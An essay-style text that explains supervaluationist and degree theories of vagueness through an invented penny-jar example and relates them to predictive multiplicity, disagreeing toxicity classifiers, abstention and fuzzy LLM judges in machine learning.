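Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, worked this theory out in detail. He treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. Suppose the whole meaning of "nice" is that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 aren't. No investigation could establish whether 14 is nice, because the meaning doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15. Someone could later decide that it is or isn't, which would add to the word's meaning without making any earlier true statement false.

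### Sharpenings and supertruth

An admissible sharpening makes a vague word completely precise while respecting all its clear cases and the logical links between cases. A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible sharpening and superfalse if it is false on every one. Fine holds that truth is supertruth, or in his words, "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". On this view, a statement that is true on some admissible sharpenings and false on others is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap.

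Suppose that "permissible", as applied to the penny jar, has just five admissible sharpenings, with last permissible numbers of 150, 180, 200, 220 and 260. A real word would have many more sharpenings. Taking 140 pennies is permissible on all five, so it is supertruly permissible. Taking 300 is permissible on none of them, so it is supertruly not permissible. Taking 200 is permissible on only three of the five, so "taking 200 pennies is permissible" has no truth value. The corresponding sentence for any other number from 151 to 260 also has no truth value. In the table, each of the five middle columns stands for one sharpening.

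| Statement | 150 | 180 | 200 | 220 | 260 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking 140 is permissible | T | T | T | T | T | supertrue |
| Taking 300 is permissible | F | F | F | F | F | superfalse |
| Taking 200 is permissible | F | F | T | T | T | neither |
| Taking 200 is permissible or not permissible | T | T | T | T | T | supertrue |
| If taking 220 is permissible, so is taking 180 | T | T | T | T | T | supertrue |
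| If taking 180 is permissible, so is taking 181 | T | F | T | T | T | neither |
| 200 is the last permissible number | F | F | T | F | F | neither |
| There is a last permissible number | T | T | T | T | T | supertrue |

On this theory, a statement that is true on four out of five sharpenings is no closer to being true than a statement that is true on just one.

The fifth statement is an example of a penumbral connection, a logical link that holds between borderline cases. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red, which is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both, but "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. The difference comes from the ways in which we could make the words precise. No sharpening counts the blob as both pink and red, but some count it as both pink and small. The truth values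 of the parts can't explain the difference, because each sentence joins two borderline statements with "and". This is also a difficulty for theories that calculate with degrees of truth.

Penumbral connections also link different words. Under Williamson's rule that falsity is the default, it could turn out that neither "permissible" nor "wrong" applies to an act. On any admissible sharpening, however, the two boundaries move together, so exactly one of the words applies to taking 200 pennies, although it is not settled which. Fine thinks such links constrain how a language can develop. If we decide that sociology is a science, we will have to say the same of psychology. Similarly, a householder who rules that taking 220 pennies is permissible has also ruled that taking 180 is permissible.

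### Excluded middle and the heap argument

"Taking 200 pennies is permissible or it isn't" is true on every sharpening, and therefore true, although neither half is true by itself. Many people find this hard to accept, because an "or" statement seems to need at least one true half. Fine replies that the objection uses "true" in two senses. One of the halves is true on any single sharpening, but a sentence is true only if it is true on every sharpening. He compares this to ambiguity. If John went to the river to fish, and not to the place where he keeps his money, then "John went to the bank" is true in one sense of "bank" and false in the other, but "either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever sense we choose.

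The comparison works only if we give "bank" the same sense both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Michael Tye's objection that if a sentence would be true however we disambiguated it, this shows only what its truth value would be after we had done so. Fine accepts that vagueness resembles ambiguity "on a grand and systematic scale", but he thinks that we know the senses of "bank" one by one, whereas we grasp the sharpenings of a vague word all together, as the possible ways of completing it. Similarly, someone can understand what an exact shade of red is without being able to specify one.

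The heap argument then fails, but different versions of it fail in different places. The version with separate conditionals is valid, but some of its premises aren't true. In the five-sharpening example, most of the conditionals are supertrue, even inside the borderline region. "If taking 170 is permissible, so is taking 171" is true on all five sharpenings, because none has its limit at 170. Of the 4,999 steps from 1 penny to 5,000, only the five that start at 150, 180, 200, 220 and 260 lack a truth value, and no step is false. If every number from 150 to 260 were an acceptable limit, 111 steps would lack a truth value.

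The general premise, "for every n, if taking n pennies is permissible then so is taking n + 1", is false on every sharpening, because each sharpening has a limit somewhere. It is therefore superfalse, even though no single step is. Its negation, that some number is the last permissible one, is supertrue. Fine offers two reasons why the premise seemed so convincing. The first is that any particular number we propose as the exception looks arbitrary. This has nothing to do with vagueness, since any particular straw we name as the one that breaks the camel's back would also look arbitrary. The second is that the exception is at a different number on each sharpening, so no number is an exception on all of them.

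### Equally good models that disagree

The closest parallel in machine learning arises when several models fit the same data equally well. Suppose a developer has examples labelled "permissible" for up to 150 pennies and "not permissible" for 261 or more, with no examples in between. Five networks could fit all of these examples but have cutoffs at 150, 180, 200, 220 and 260. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) named this phenomenon in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if competing models make conflicting predictions about individual cases. Models count as competing if their error rates are within some tolerance of the best model's. The set of competing models is often called the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

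They measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the proportion of cases on which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline model, the one someone would actually use. Discrepancy is the largest proportion of predictions that could change if a single competitor replaced the baseline. If the network with its cutoff at 200 is the baseline for the penny jar, ambiguity is 110 cases in 5,000, or 2.2%. Discrepancy is 1.2%, because switching to the network with its cutoff at 260 changes 60 predictions, more than any other switch.

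In real data the numbers can be far larger. Marx and colleagues studied eight datasets on people in the American criminal justice system and searched for every simple linear classifier with an error rate no more than one percentage point above the best. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of the people received conflicting predictions. In one well-known dataset of 5,380 people, where the task was to predict whether they would be arrested again, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

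A large literature has followed, and predictive multiplicity is the subject of 35% of the papers covered by the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), competing models can arise from choices made while building them, noise in the data and randomness in training. Randomness in training is enough by itself, as Gomez, Machado and colleagues showed for the value predicate "toxic" in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). They trained a small language model 40 times to detect toxic statements, using the same data each time. They changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the model's final layer and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a widely used toxicity detector. On one large dataset, these versions disagreed on 34% of the statements.

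A trained network can come much closer than a person does to having a complete sharpening of a language. Some philosophers doubt whether anyone could adopt a complete sharpening, since most would be too complicated to remember. But a network with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and a threshold will give a verdict on any case that someone can describe to it, although changing the prompt may change which sharpening it has.

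### Admissible or merely mistaken

But conflict between good models isn't by itself evidence of vagueness. Whether somebody was arrested again is a matter of record, and the classifiers that Marx and colleagues studied gave conflicting results because the data didn't contain enough information to predict it. In the dataset where ambiguity was 44%, the best classifier was wrong about a third of the people. This kind of conflict is much closer to the ignorance that epistemicists describe than to a gap in meaning.

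They also construct a small example in which all the conflict comes from error. It has 100 data points in four groups of 25, and the points in each group share the same correct label. No linear classifier can label all four groups correctly, but four different ones each get three groups right, and each is wrong about a different group. These four are equally accurate, and they disagree about every point. Every case is clear and none of the classifiers is admissible, but someone who treated the classifiers as sharpenings would conclude that there are no clear cases.

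A trained model can count as an admissible sharpening only if it gets every clear case right. Many of the toxicity detectors apparently don't. Gomez and colleagues found that the models often disagreed with one another about statements on which human annotators were unanimous. At least one side in each of these disagreements was probably mistaken, though unanimity among a few people is weak evidence. Three annotators who chose at random between "toxic" and "not toxic" would all agree one time in four.

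Overall accuracy is a poor test of this condition. Suppose the labels in the penny data follow the majority of speakers, who switch at 200. A network with its cutoff at 260 then differs from 60 labels, all on borderline cases where supervaluationists hold that there is no fact to get wrong. Another network has its cutoff at 200 but also classifies taking any number of pennies from 5 to 30 as forbidden. It gets only 26 labels wrong, so its accuracy is higher, but all its errors are on clear cases. A developer who kept only the most accurate models could easily choose the second network over the first, even though only the first is admissible.

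The model must also respect penumbral connections, which we can't check by looking at verdicts one at a time. A network whose verdict switches back and forth between 189 and 191 pennies is not an admissible sharpening, although each of those verdicts would be acceptable as part of a different pattern. Sampling causes the same problem even in a model whose scores are orderly. If the invented model from the penny example draws each verdict at random according to its score, then about one time in seven it will call taking 220 pennies permissible and taking 180 not permissible, and no single sharpening fits both answers.

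Networks trained in the same way on the same examples can also agree on cases that the examples don't settle. They might all put their cutoffs between 195 and 210, for instance, because their training favours the middle of an unlabelled region. They would then all classify taking 180 pennies as permissible. A cruder search by Marx and colleagues provides evidence that this happens. They fitted 1,100 models by varying two settings of a standard method and found an ambiguity of 10%, where the exact search had found 44%. So a verdict may not be supertrue even if 35 retrained networks all give it.

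Some of the conflict disappears as models improve. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance contradicted one another about individual patients, and that models with greater capacity contradicted one another less, because they were more accurate. The conflict that disappeared was presumably due to error. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose removing conflict deliberately by correcting labels that no good model can predict, using held-out data to repair a model that is biased in some region, or adjusting the predictions of pairs of models that disagree about a region. One can then train a single model on the reconciled predictions. This is an improvement if the models were making mistakes. But if they were drawing different acceptable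 lines, the procedure picks one, and users of the final model can't tell that there were others.

### A gap needs a third answer

A single network that always outputs "permissible" or "not permissible" has no gap. At best it behaves like one sharpening, and when it calls taking 200 pennies permissible, its output is neither true nor false on Fine's theory. A majority vote among five networks also has a cutoff, because the vote is three to two for "permissible" at 200 pennies and three to two against at 201.

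A gap appears only if the system can abstain. The simplest rule is to give a verdict when all the competing models agree and abstain otherwise. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that ambiguity then measures how often the system abstains. With the five penny networks, the system would abstain on 151 to 260 pennies. A single network can also abstain, for instance whenever its score lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which for the invented model means from 113 to 288 pennies. But these limits depend on one model's score and the operator's choice of thresholds, and they need not match the range over which admissible sharpenings differ. Abstaining doesn't favour supervaluationism over its rivals either. An epistemicist would also want the system to abstain, because it doesn't know the answer.

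Abstentions would affect some people more than others. Gomez and colleagues found conflicting verdicts on 38% of statements about race, but on only 20% of misogynistic or misandrist statements. A moderation system that passed every conflict to a human reviewer would therefore delay a much larger share of the statements about race. It could instead publish its verdict and report that the models conflict. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI law, similarly proposes that providers of high-risk systems deliberately search for other models of comparable accuracy, and tell the organisations that use a system where the models' predictions conflict.

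*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a different approach, which preserves the proportions of the disagreement. Researchers trained sets of eight reward models, networks that predict which of two answers people will prefer, aiming for the share of models that rated an answer higher to match the share of people who voted for it. The sets matched the votes better than any single model that picks a winner could, and most of the gain came from the first six models. This approach describes a divided public well, but it differs from supervaluationism, which treats a claim the same way whether one sharpening makes it false or four do.

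### A last number that is no number in particular

The most common complaint against supervaluationists is that they assert "there is a last permissible number" but won't accept any particular number as the last. They reply that it is true that some number is the last permissible one, but there is no particular number for which it is true that it is the last, and only such a number would be a sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a worry about whether this is honest, since the supervaluationist seems to assert that there is a threshold and then add that there isn't really one. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, grants that it is counterintuitive here but argues that we should accept it because it does better overall than any rival.

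Denying that there is a cutoff is not enough to remove the discomfort. Suppose we say that taking 1 penny is permissible and taking 5,000 isn't, and then deny, for each number, that taking that many is permissible while taking one more isn't. Holliday (2024) explains in *Vagueness and the Connectives* that these statements are jointly inconsistent in classical logic, and even in intuitionistic logic, a weaker system without excluded middle. Fine, the best-known supervaluationist, eventually decided that the theory's treatment of cutoffs was not good enough. According to Holliday, the logic Fine has since developed for vagueness allows us to make all these statements, but only by giving up some further principles and excluded middle, the law that supervaluationism was designed to keep.

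The objection has much less force when applied to a set of models. "Every model has a last permissible number" and "some number is last for every model" are different claims, and only the first is true of the five networks. But somebody usually has to choose one network to deploy, and its last permissible number then becomes the limit. The verdict on a person who takes 210 pennies therefore depends on which network was chosen. Gomez and colleagues compare a moderation model whose verdict depends on its random seed to a judge who decides a case by tossing a coin. The comparison is apt for borderline statements even if the deployed model is admissible.

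### Truth and the rules of inference

Supervaluationists say their theory keeps classical logic, and for a language without words like "definitely", it does count the same arguments as valid. But some classical rules fail once we add such a word. Let "definitely permissible" mean permissible on every admissible sharpening. Whenever "taking 200 pennies is permissible" is supertrue, "taking 200 pennies is definitely permissible" is also supertrue, so the second follows from the first. The classical rule of conditional proof would then let us conclude "if taking 200 pennies is permissible, then it is definitely permissible". But that conditional is false on the three sharpenings where taking 200 is permissible, since taking 200 isn't definitely permissible. Contraposition also fails, because it would let us infer from the true statement that taking 200 pennies isn't definitely permissible that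 it isn't permissible, which is false on those same three sharpenings.

Fine noticed this himself and gave a replacement, at least for the case where "definitely" is itself precise. If B follows from A, we may conclude "if definitely A, then B", though not "if A, then B". If penumbral connections count towards what follows from what, some of the rules fail even without the word "definitely", according to a result by Delia Graff Fara described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Otherwise, the rules fail only when we talk about definiteness, which seems a minor limitation.

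People who work with sets of models can make the mistake that these rules would allow. Suppose a platform removes every post that its models don't unanimously clear. This may be a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the removed posts were toxic, just as "not definitely permissible" doesn't imply "not permissible".

A related objection concerns truth. Williamson's argument for bivalence relied on the principle that if an utterance says that P, then it is true if and only if P. Supervaluationists, who keep excluded middle, can't combine that principle with truth-value gaps. Fine distinguishes two notions of truth. The first satisfies the principle and is exactly as vague as the statement it applies to. The second, which he takes to be the ordinary notion, means "definitely true" in the first sense and doesn't satisfy the principle. Nicholas Smith prefers to drop the claim that supertruth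 is truth. On his view, a vague word has many acceptable interpretations, and calling a statement "simply true" is a convenient way of reporting that it holds on all of them. This view suits sets of models rather well, because we can report that 35 classifiers agreed without a new theory of truth.

### Which sharpenings are admissible?

In the five-sharpening example, taking 150 pennies is definitely permissible and taking 151 is borderline, so there is still an exact line between the definite cases and the borderline ones. That line exists only because the example specified exactly which sharpenings are admissible, which we couldn't do in practice. A limit of 2 pennies may be absurdly strict and a limit of 150 acceptable, but we would hesitate over some limits between them. If it is unclear whether a limit of 145 is admissible, it is also unclear whether taking 148 pennies is supertruly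 permissible.

Fine accepts that "admissible" is vague and builds this into the theory. Besides choosing a sharpening of "permissible", one must choose a set of sharpenings to count as admissible, then a set of such sets, and so on. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making all these choices. Fine concedes that a puzzle remains. Either the admissible choices form a definite totality, and there is an exact line between the statements true on all of them and the rest, or what our language means is an intrinsically vague fact. An epistemicist will say that the first option brings back the kind of sharp boundary the theory was supposed to avoid, in a place where it is even harder to find.

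Engineers decide which models are acceptable by choosing a tolerance. Gomez and colleagues note that there is no standard way to choose one. They used a statistical method with a confidence level of 95%, which led them to keep 35 of their 40 retrained models, and 16 of 20 in a second experiment with a different model. A looser tolerance lets in more models, which can widen the gap but never narrow it, because a case falls into the gap if even one model classifies it differently from the rest. One bad network that classifies taking 5 pennies as impermissible would make a clear case look borderline. Somebody has to exclude that network because taking 5 pennies is clearly permissible, and they can't learn that by counting the models that agree.

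## Degree theories and partial truth

Supervaluationists treat "taking 160 pennies is permissible" and "taking 250 pennies is permissible" alike, because both lack a truth value. Yet the statement about 160 seems closer to being true. Degree theorists explain this by holding that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. The statement about 160 pennies might be true to degree 0.73, for instance, and the one about 250 to degree 0.22.

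The engineer Lotfi Zadeh popularized the idea in 1965 by introducing fuzzy sets. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, but a fuzzy set contains it to some degree. Morgan (1998), in *Fuzzy logic*, explains that specifying a fuzzy set requires giving the extent to which every item in the universe belongs to it. Zadeh wanted a tool for engineering and science, and engineers adopted it. Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that an accurate theory of vagueness has to include degrees of truth, but Fermüller (2010), in a review with the same title, notes that philosophers had until then almost universally rejected such theories.

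### Closeness

Smith's case rests on a definition of vagueness that he calls closeness. As Fermüller states it, a word F is vague exactly when, for any two things a and b that are very similar in the respects relevant to F, "a is F" and "b is F" are very similar in truth. A word that was true of everything would pass this test without being vague, so Smith also requires that there be some set of things, linked by chains of very similar neighbours, that includes two things for which the statements are not similar in truth. The numbers of pennies from 1 to 5,000 form such a set for "permissible".

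Weatherson (2004), in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, points out that Smith never defines the relevant respects precisely, though the idea is clear enough for "tall", where only height matters. It is less clear for the jar, because the number of pennies matters but how badly somebody needs change may matter too, and people can disagree about which factors affect whether an act is permissible.

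Closeness is weaker than tolerance because it allows a small difference in truth between neighbouring statements. If "permissible" were tolerant, neighbouring statements would have to be equally true, so every statement in the series would have the same truth value. Smith thinks that people who accept closeness will often act as if they believed tolerance, since a tiny difference in truth rarely matters to anyone, and that this is why the heap argument is so persuasive.

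If there are only two truth values, neighbouring statements are either exactly alike in truth or as different as they could be. A series that starts with a truth and ends with a falsehood must therefore contain a sudden jump, which Smith calls a jolt. We expect a jolt from "weighs over 20 kilograms" but not from "heavy". An epistemicist will deny that vague words satisfy closeness. Fermüller doesn't think this is a fair complaint about the definition, because the definition is the core of Smith's theory, which he defends against rival theories. But the epistemicist's denial does mean that closeness can't be used to refute someone who already believes in a last permissible number.

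We may not need infinitely many values to avoid the jolt either. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022) argue that three are enough. Suppose statements about up to 112 pennies are true, those about 113 to 288 are half true, and the rest are false. If truth values that differ by one half count as close, neighbouring statements always have close values. Whether they should count as close is debatable, and most people would find the change between 112 and 113 just as arbitrary as a single cutoff.

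### Calculating with degrees

A degree theory also needs rules for compound statements. If a and b are the degrees of A and B, the best-known rules are:

- "not A" has degree 1 − a
- "A and B" has degree min(a, b), the lower of the two
- "A or B" has degree max(a, b), the higher of the two
- "if A then B" has degree min(1, 1 − a + b)

The last rule, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, makes a conditional wholly true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, the conditional falls short of full truth by the difference between A's degree of truth and B's. When every degree is 0 or 1, all four rules agree with classical logic.

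Suppose the invented model's scores for the penny jar were degrees of truth. "Taking 200 pennies is permissible" would have degree 0.503 and "taking 201 pennies is permissible" would have degree 0.497. The conditional linking them would have degree 1 − 0.503 + 0.497, or 0.994, which is the lowest of any conditional in the series because the curve is steepest there. Each conditional falls only slightly short of 1, but the shortfalls add up to 0.993, the entire difference between the degree for 1 penny and the degree for 5,000. The argument therefore starts from a statement that is almost completely true, uses only conditionals that are at least 0.99 true, and reaches a conclusion whose degree is zero to more than fifty decimal places. On this account, we find each conditional compelling because it is nearly true.

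Whether modus ponens is a good rule depends on what a degree theorist means by a valid argument. Kenton Machina proposed that a valid argument's conclusion is never less true than its least true premise. Modus ponens is invalid by that standard, since at 200 pennies the premises have degrees of truth 0.503 and 0.994 and the conclusion has 0.497. Another definition requires only that wholly true premises lead to a wholly true conclusion. Modus ponens is then valid, but its validity gives us no information about the conclusion when a premise is slightly less than wholly true, as most of what people say is. Dorothy Edgington complained that either definition leaves us "inferentially impotent in the presence of vagueness".

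The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes a better answer, which uses a stronger "and". The strong conjunction of A and B has degree max(a + b − 1, 0), so their shortfalls from full truth add up. An instance of modus ponens is sound if its conclusion is at least as true as the strong conjunction of its premises. At 200 pennies that conjunction has degree 0.503 + 0.994 − 1, or 0.497, exactly the degree of the conclusion. Because the shortfalls accumulate, we can rely on a few steps of the argument but not on several hundred.

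### Taking 170 but not 160

The sentence "taking 170 pennies is permissible and taking 160 is not" is false wherever the limit is, because anyone who may take 170 may take 160. But its first half has degree 0.68 and its second half has degree 1 − 0.73, so the minimum rule gives the whole sentence degree 0.27, which makes it truer than "taking 250 pennies is permissible". This is Fine's objection from penumbral connections, applied to pennies. The minimum rule uses only the degrees of the two halves, which don't show how the halves are related.

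A betting game devised by Robin Giles helps explain where the 0.27 comes from. The game pairs each simple statement with an experiment whose result may vary between runs, and anyone who asserts the statement pays a dollar if the experiment fails. The experiment could be sampling a verdict from the model. If I assert "A and B", my opponent picks one half for me to defend. If we both play rationally, my expected loss in dollars is 1 minus the statement's degree of truth under Łukasiewicz's rules. My opponent would pick "taking 160 is not permissible", and I would expect to lose 73 cents, which corresponds to a degree of 0.27. I never have to defend both halves together, although the problem with the sentence is that they can't both be true.

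Edgington replies by giving up the assumption that the degree of a compound depends only on the degrees of its parts. Her degrees, which she calls verities, measure closeness to clear truth and behave like probabilities. As Keefe (2021) explains in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, the conditional verity of B given A is the verity B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true, and the verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the conditional verity of B given A. If we decide that taking 170 pennies is permissible, we must say the same of 160, so "Taking 160 is not permissible" has a conditional verity of 0. The verity of "Taking 170 is permissible and taking 160 is not" is therefore 0.68 × 0, which is 0.

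Fuzzy logicians can get the same result with the strong "and", since 0.68 + 0.27 − 1 is below zero. Fermüller notes that they study a broad class of functions for "and", on the assumption that the word can coherently have different meanings. But the strong "and" has its own problems:

| Sentence | Minimum rule | Strong "and" | Verity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking 170 is permissible and taking 160 is not | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
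| Taking 170 is permissible and taking 160 is too | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Taking 200 is permissible and taking 200 is not | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Adding "and taking 160 is too" to a claim about 170 shouldn't make it any less true, yet the strong "and" lowers its degree of truth from 0.68 to 0.42. Using whichever "and" gives the right answer would mean choosing the rule to fit the sentence, whereas Edgington's single rule gives the right answer in all three cases.

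Smith instead doubts that knowing a language gives people reliable verdicts on compounds of borderline statements, so a philosopher's feeling that one of them is plainly false may not be evidence about meaning. This doubt is reasonable for "taking 200 is permissible and it isn't", which people do sometimes accept as a description of a borderline case. It is less convincing for the sentence about 170 and 160, which we can reject just by knowing that taking fewer pennies is never worse.

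Smith can still keep classical logic, because he defines validity differently. In his theory an argument is valid if, whenever its premises are all more than half true, its conclusion is at least half true. A contradiction is never more than half true and excluded middle is never less than half true, so his definition treats both as classical logic does. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, objects that this keeps classical logic in name only. Smith also holds that our confidence in a statement should match its expected degree of truth. Someone who knows that a statement is half true should therefore be 50% confident in the contradiction formed from it, although anyone who accepts classical logic is supposed to reject contradictions outright.

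### What verities measure

Edgington's treatment of the heap argument resembles a familiar account of error in books. A careful author can reasonably believe every sentence in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake, if she is slightly unsure of each sentence, because many small doubts can add up to a large one. Edgington shows that shortfalls in verity, measured from 1, can add up in the same way. The shortfall of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' shortfalls, so ten premises that each have a verity of 0.9 can have a conclusion with a verity of 0.

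Keefe, a supervaluationist, thinks the comparison fails for the short version of the heap argument, which has one general premise, "for every n, if taking n pennies is permissible then so is taking n + 1". Nobody is tempted to believe that the whole book is free of error, but the general premise is as compelling as any single step. Yet its verity is 0, since there must be a last permissible number somewhere. Edgington therefore can't say that it seems true because it is nearly true. She replies that the version with many separate premises is the basic one. Keefe is unpersuaded, because most people have never considered the step from 237 to 238 and believe it only because they believe in general that one penny is too little to matter.

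Degree theorists avoid this difficulty if they treat a general statement as exactly as true as its least true instance, since the premise then has degree 0.994. Keefe objects that we now have an argument with only two premises, both nearly true, and a wholly false conclusion. If such short arguments can fail, it is hard to know which ones to trust. But the argument is longer than it looks, because reaching 5,000 pennies requires applying the general premise 4,999 times. The strong "and" was introduced partly because applying a nearly true premise twice may lose more truth than applying it once. This answers Keefe's objection reasonably well, though ordinary reasoners don't count how often they have used a premise.

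It is also unclear what a verity is. Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't explain what verities derive from or why they should be probabilities. They suggest that verities may derive from how our concepts relate to one another, in a theory that represents concepts spatially. Verities can also be interpreted in terms of sharpenings. Suppose we weight each number n, as a candidate for the last permissible number, by how much the penny curve drops between n and n + 1. The sharpenings on which taking 160 is permissible then have a total weight of 0.73. Edgington treats such proportions as an aid to understanding, whereas Williams recommends such a theory to anyone who wants degrees of truth without half-true contradictions.

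So a single curve can represent fuzzy degrees, verities or weighted sharpenings. These theories can give the same value to every simple statement in the series and differ only on compound statements. A network's scores for 5,000 simple questions about the jar therefore could not show which theory, if any, described the network.

### Why 0.73 and not 0.74?

It seems absurd that our loose use of "permissible" should fix its degree at exactly 0.73 for 160 pennies. Fermüller gives the example of Peter, who is a rather nice guy but surely not nice to degree 0.873. Degree theorists wanted to avoid an arbitrary line between true and false, but they seem to have drawn infinitely many, such as the line between statements true to a degree above 0.73 and the rest. Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a comparison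 that favors degree theories. A triangle is a bad model of a circle, but adding more straight sides gives a better one. This comparison helps degree theorists only if their numbers are a model, since a circle doesn't actually have straight sides.

Smith accepts that nothing fixes the exact number. His full theory, fuzzy plurivaluationism, combines degrees with an idea close to supervaluationism. Many interpretations of "permissible" are acceptable, and each assigns a degree to every case. Suppose the curves of the two networks trained from different starting points are both acceptable. Taking 160 pennies is permissible to degree 0.73 on one curve and 0.67 on the other, and there is no fact about which is right. On both curves, taking 160 is more permissible than taking 170, so we can say that without qualification.

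Allowing many acceptable interpretations deals with false precision, but it also lets a supervaluationist ask why each interpretation needs degrees, since a set of sharp boundaries would leave the exact limit unsettled too. Smith answers that every sharp boundary has a jolt. According to Williams, Smith holds that vagueness consists in the gradual change, and that the lack of a settled boundary is a separate phenomenon. This is surprising, because many people would say that the unsettled boundary is what makes a word vague.

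Higher-order vagueness raises a similar question about where the clear cases end. If the curve reaches exactly 1 for small numbers of pennies, there is a last number for which "permissible" is wholly true. If it never quite reaches 1, as with the invented curve, there is no such line, but "taking one penny is permissible" has degree 0.993, and we would normally call it simply true. Smith can accept the line, because a fall from 1 to 0.999 is small and different acceptable interpretations put it in different places. He thinks people who ask for borderline cases of borderline cases really want a gradual transition, which closeness already provides. Williams reports that Smith takes "acceptable interpretation" not to be vague itself, although nothing may settle exactly what it applies to. Fermüller doubts that this is enough for ordinary language, where linguists have to explain how "definitively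 very tall" differs from "very definitively tall".

Another problem is that degrees put every statement in a single order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two reddish patches may differ in hue and in brightness, so that neither is redder than the other. Harms can differ in the same way. If an insult causes lasting embarrassment and a shove causes a bruise, there may be no answer to which is more harmful. Assigning each a degree of harmfulness between 0 and 1 forces an answer, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

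### Scores that look like degrees

The theory seems to fit networks well. A network's score lies between 0 and 1, and the invented score changes so little with each penny that it seems to satisfy closeness. Morgan mentions the demand for a number for every item in the universe, and a network can meet even that demand for anything that someone can describe to it.

But closeness is a claim about truth, and a model's score can vary smoothly even when truth does not come in degrees. Suppose we show a model photographs of suitcases and ask whether each one weighs over 20 kilograms. The score will probably rise gradually with the size of the suitcase, although "weighs over 20 kilograms" is precise and is either true or false of each suitcase. A score of 0.73 here measures uncertainty about the weight.

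Training fits the network's score to how often people call an act permissible, in text or in labels. It does this whether people are reporting a partial truth, making mistakes or drawing sharp lines in different places, so it gives no reason to expect the score to measure anything other than that frequency.

Rescaling also changes the scores without changing their order or, at a threshold of 0.5, any verdict. If scores were degrees of truth, an operator who lowered the temperature to 0.5 would make "taking 160 pennies is permissible" truer, raising it from 0.73 to 0.88, and would lower the sentence about taking 170 but not 160 from 0.27 to 0.12. Anyone who treats scores as degrees of truth has to justify choosing one scale over the others, and can't do so by appealing to the verdicts.

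A degree theorist could respond by using only the order of the scores, as in the logic named after Kurt Gödel and Michael Dummett. The encyclopedia's article on fuzzy logic calls it "a logic of comparative truth". In this logic, a conditional is wholly true if its second half is at least as true as its first, and otherwise it has the degree of its second half. The logic therefore still works when the scores are rescaled. But "if taking 250 is permissible, so is taking 251" now has degree 0.22, so the steps of the heap argument are no longer nearly true, and the degree theorist can't use their being nearly true to explain why people accept them.

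On Smith's account, an ideal reasoner who knew all the facts would be exactly 0.73 confident in a statement that was 0.73 true. Scores match degrees of truth in this way only when the facts are known. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to somebody having taken 100 pennies and 0.5 to 300, its expected degree of truth is about 0.50. It would have the same score if it assigned a probability of 1 to the person having taken 200.

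Williams describes an alternative in which an all-knowing reasoner could be disposed to judge a partly true statement true some of the time and false the rest. This is a fairly good description of a chatbot that samples its verdicts and answers "permissible" 73 times out of 100. Williams counts this as a different theory from Smith's, even though the mathematics of the degrees is the same. A developer who adopted Smith's theory would want the model to report 0.73 consistently, but on the alternative its changing answers would already be correct.

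### A judge trained to give fuzzy grades

Zheng, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge*, tried to build partial judgments into a model. Medical students at the University of Cincinnati practise by questioning a simulated patient, and the researchers wanted to assess what the students wrote without forcing every message into "pass" or "fail". They collected 2,302 messages, which seven judges, including medical professionals, graded independently on four criteria:

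| Criterion | Labels, from worst to best | Accuracy on test messages |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | unprofessional, borderline, appropriate | 84% |
| Medical relevance | irrelevant, partially relevant, relevant | 82% |
| Ethical behaviour | dangerous, unsafe, questionable, mostly safe, safe | 82% |
| Contextual distraction | highly distracting, moderately distracting, questionable, not distracting | 83% |

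When the judges disagreed, the researchers kept the most common label. They fine-tuned existing language models on 70% of the messages, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%. During testing, they also put several graded examples in the prompt. This combination did better than either prompting alone or always choosing the most common label.

The result shows that a model can learn to use labels such as "borderline" and "mostly safe" roughly as a panel does. In one sample annotation, a student's message calling the patient an idiot is rated unprofessional and irrelevant but "mostly safe". A pass-or-fail grade would lose these distinctions, which are useful for teaching.

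However, they are not degrees of truth, because the judges chose one label from a short list, while Zadeh's sets assign each item a number. Taking the most common label removed most of the remaining gradation. A message that four judges called "borderline" and three called "appropriate" got the same training label as one that all seven called "borderline". The researchers also trained the models with cross-entropy, a penalty that depends only on the probability a model gives to the chosen label. If that label is "appropriate" and the model gives it 0.6, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "borderline" or to "unprofessional", so it doesn't teach the model that "borderline" lies between the other two.

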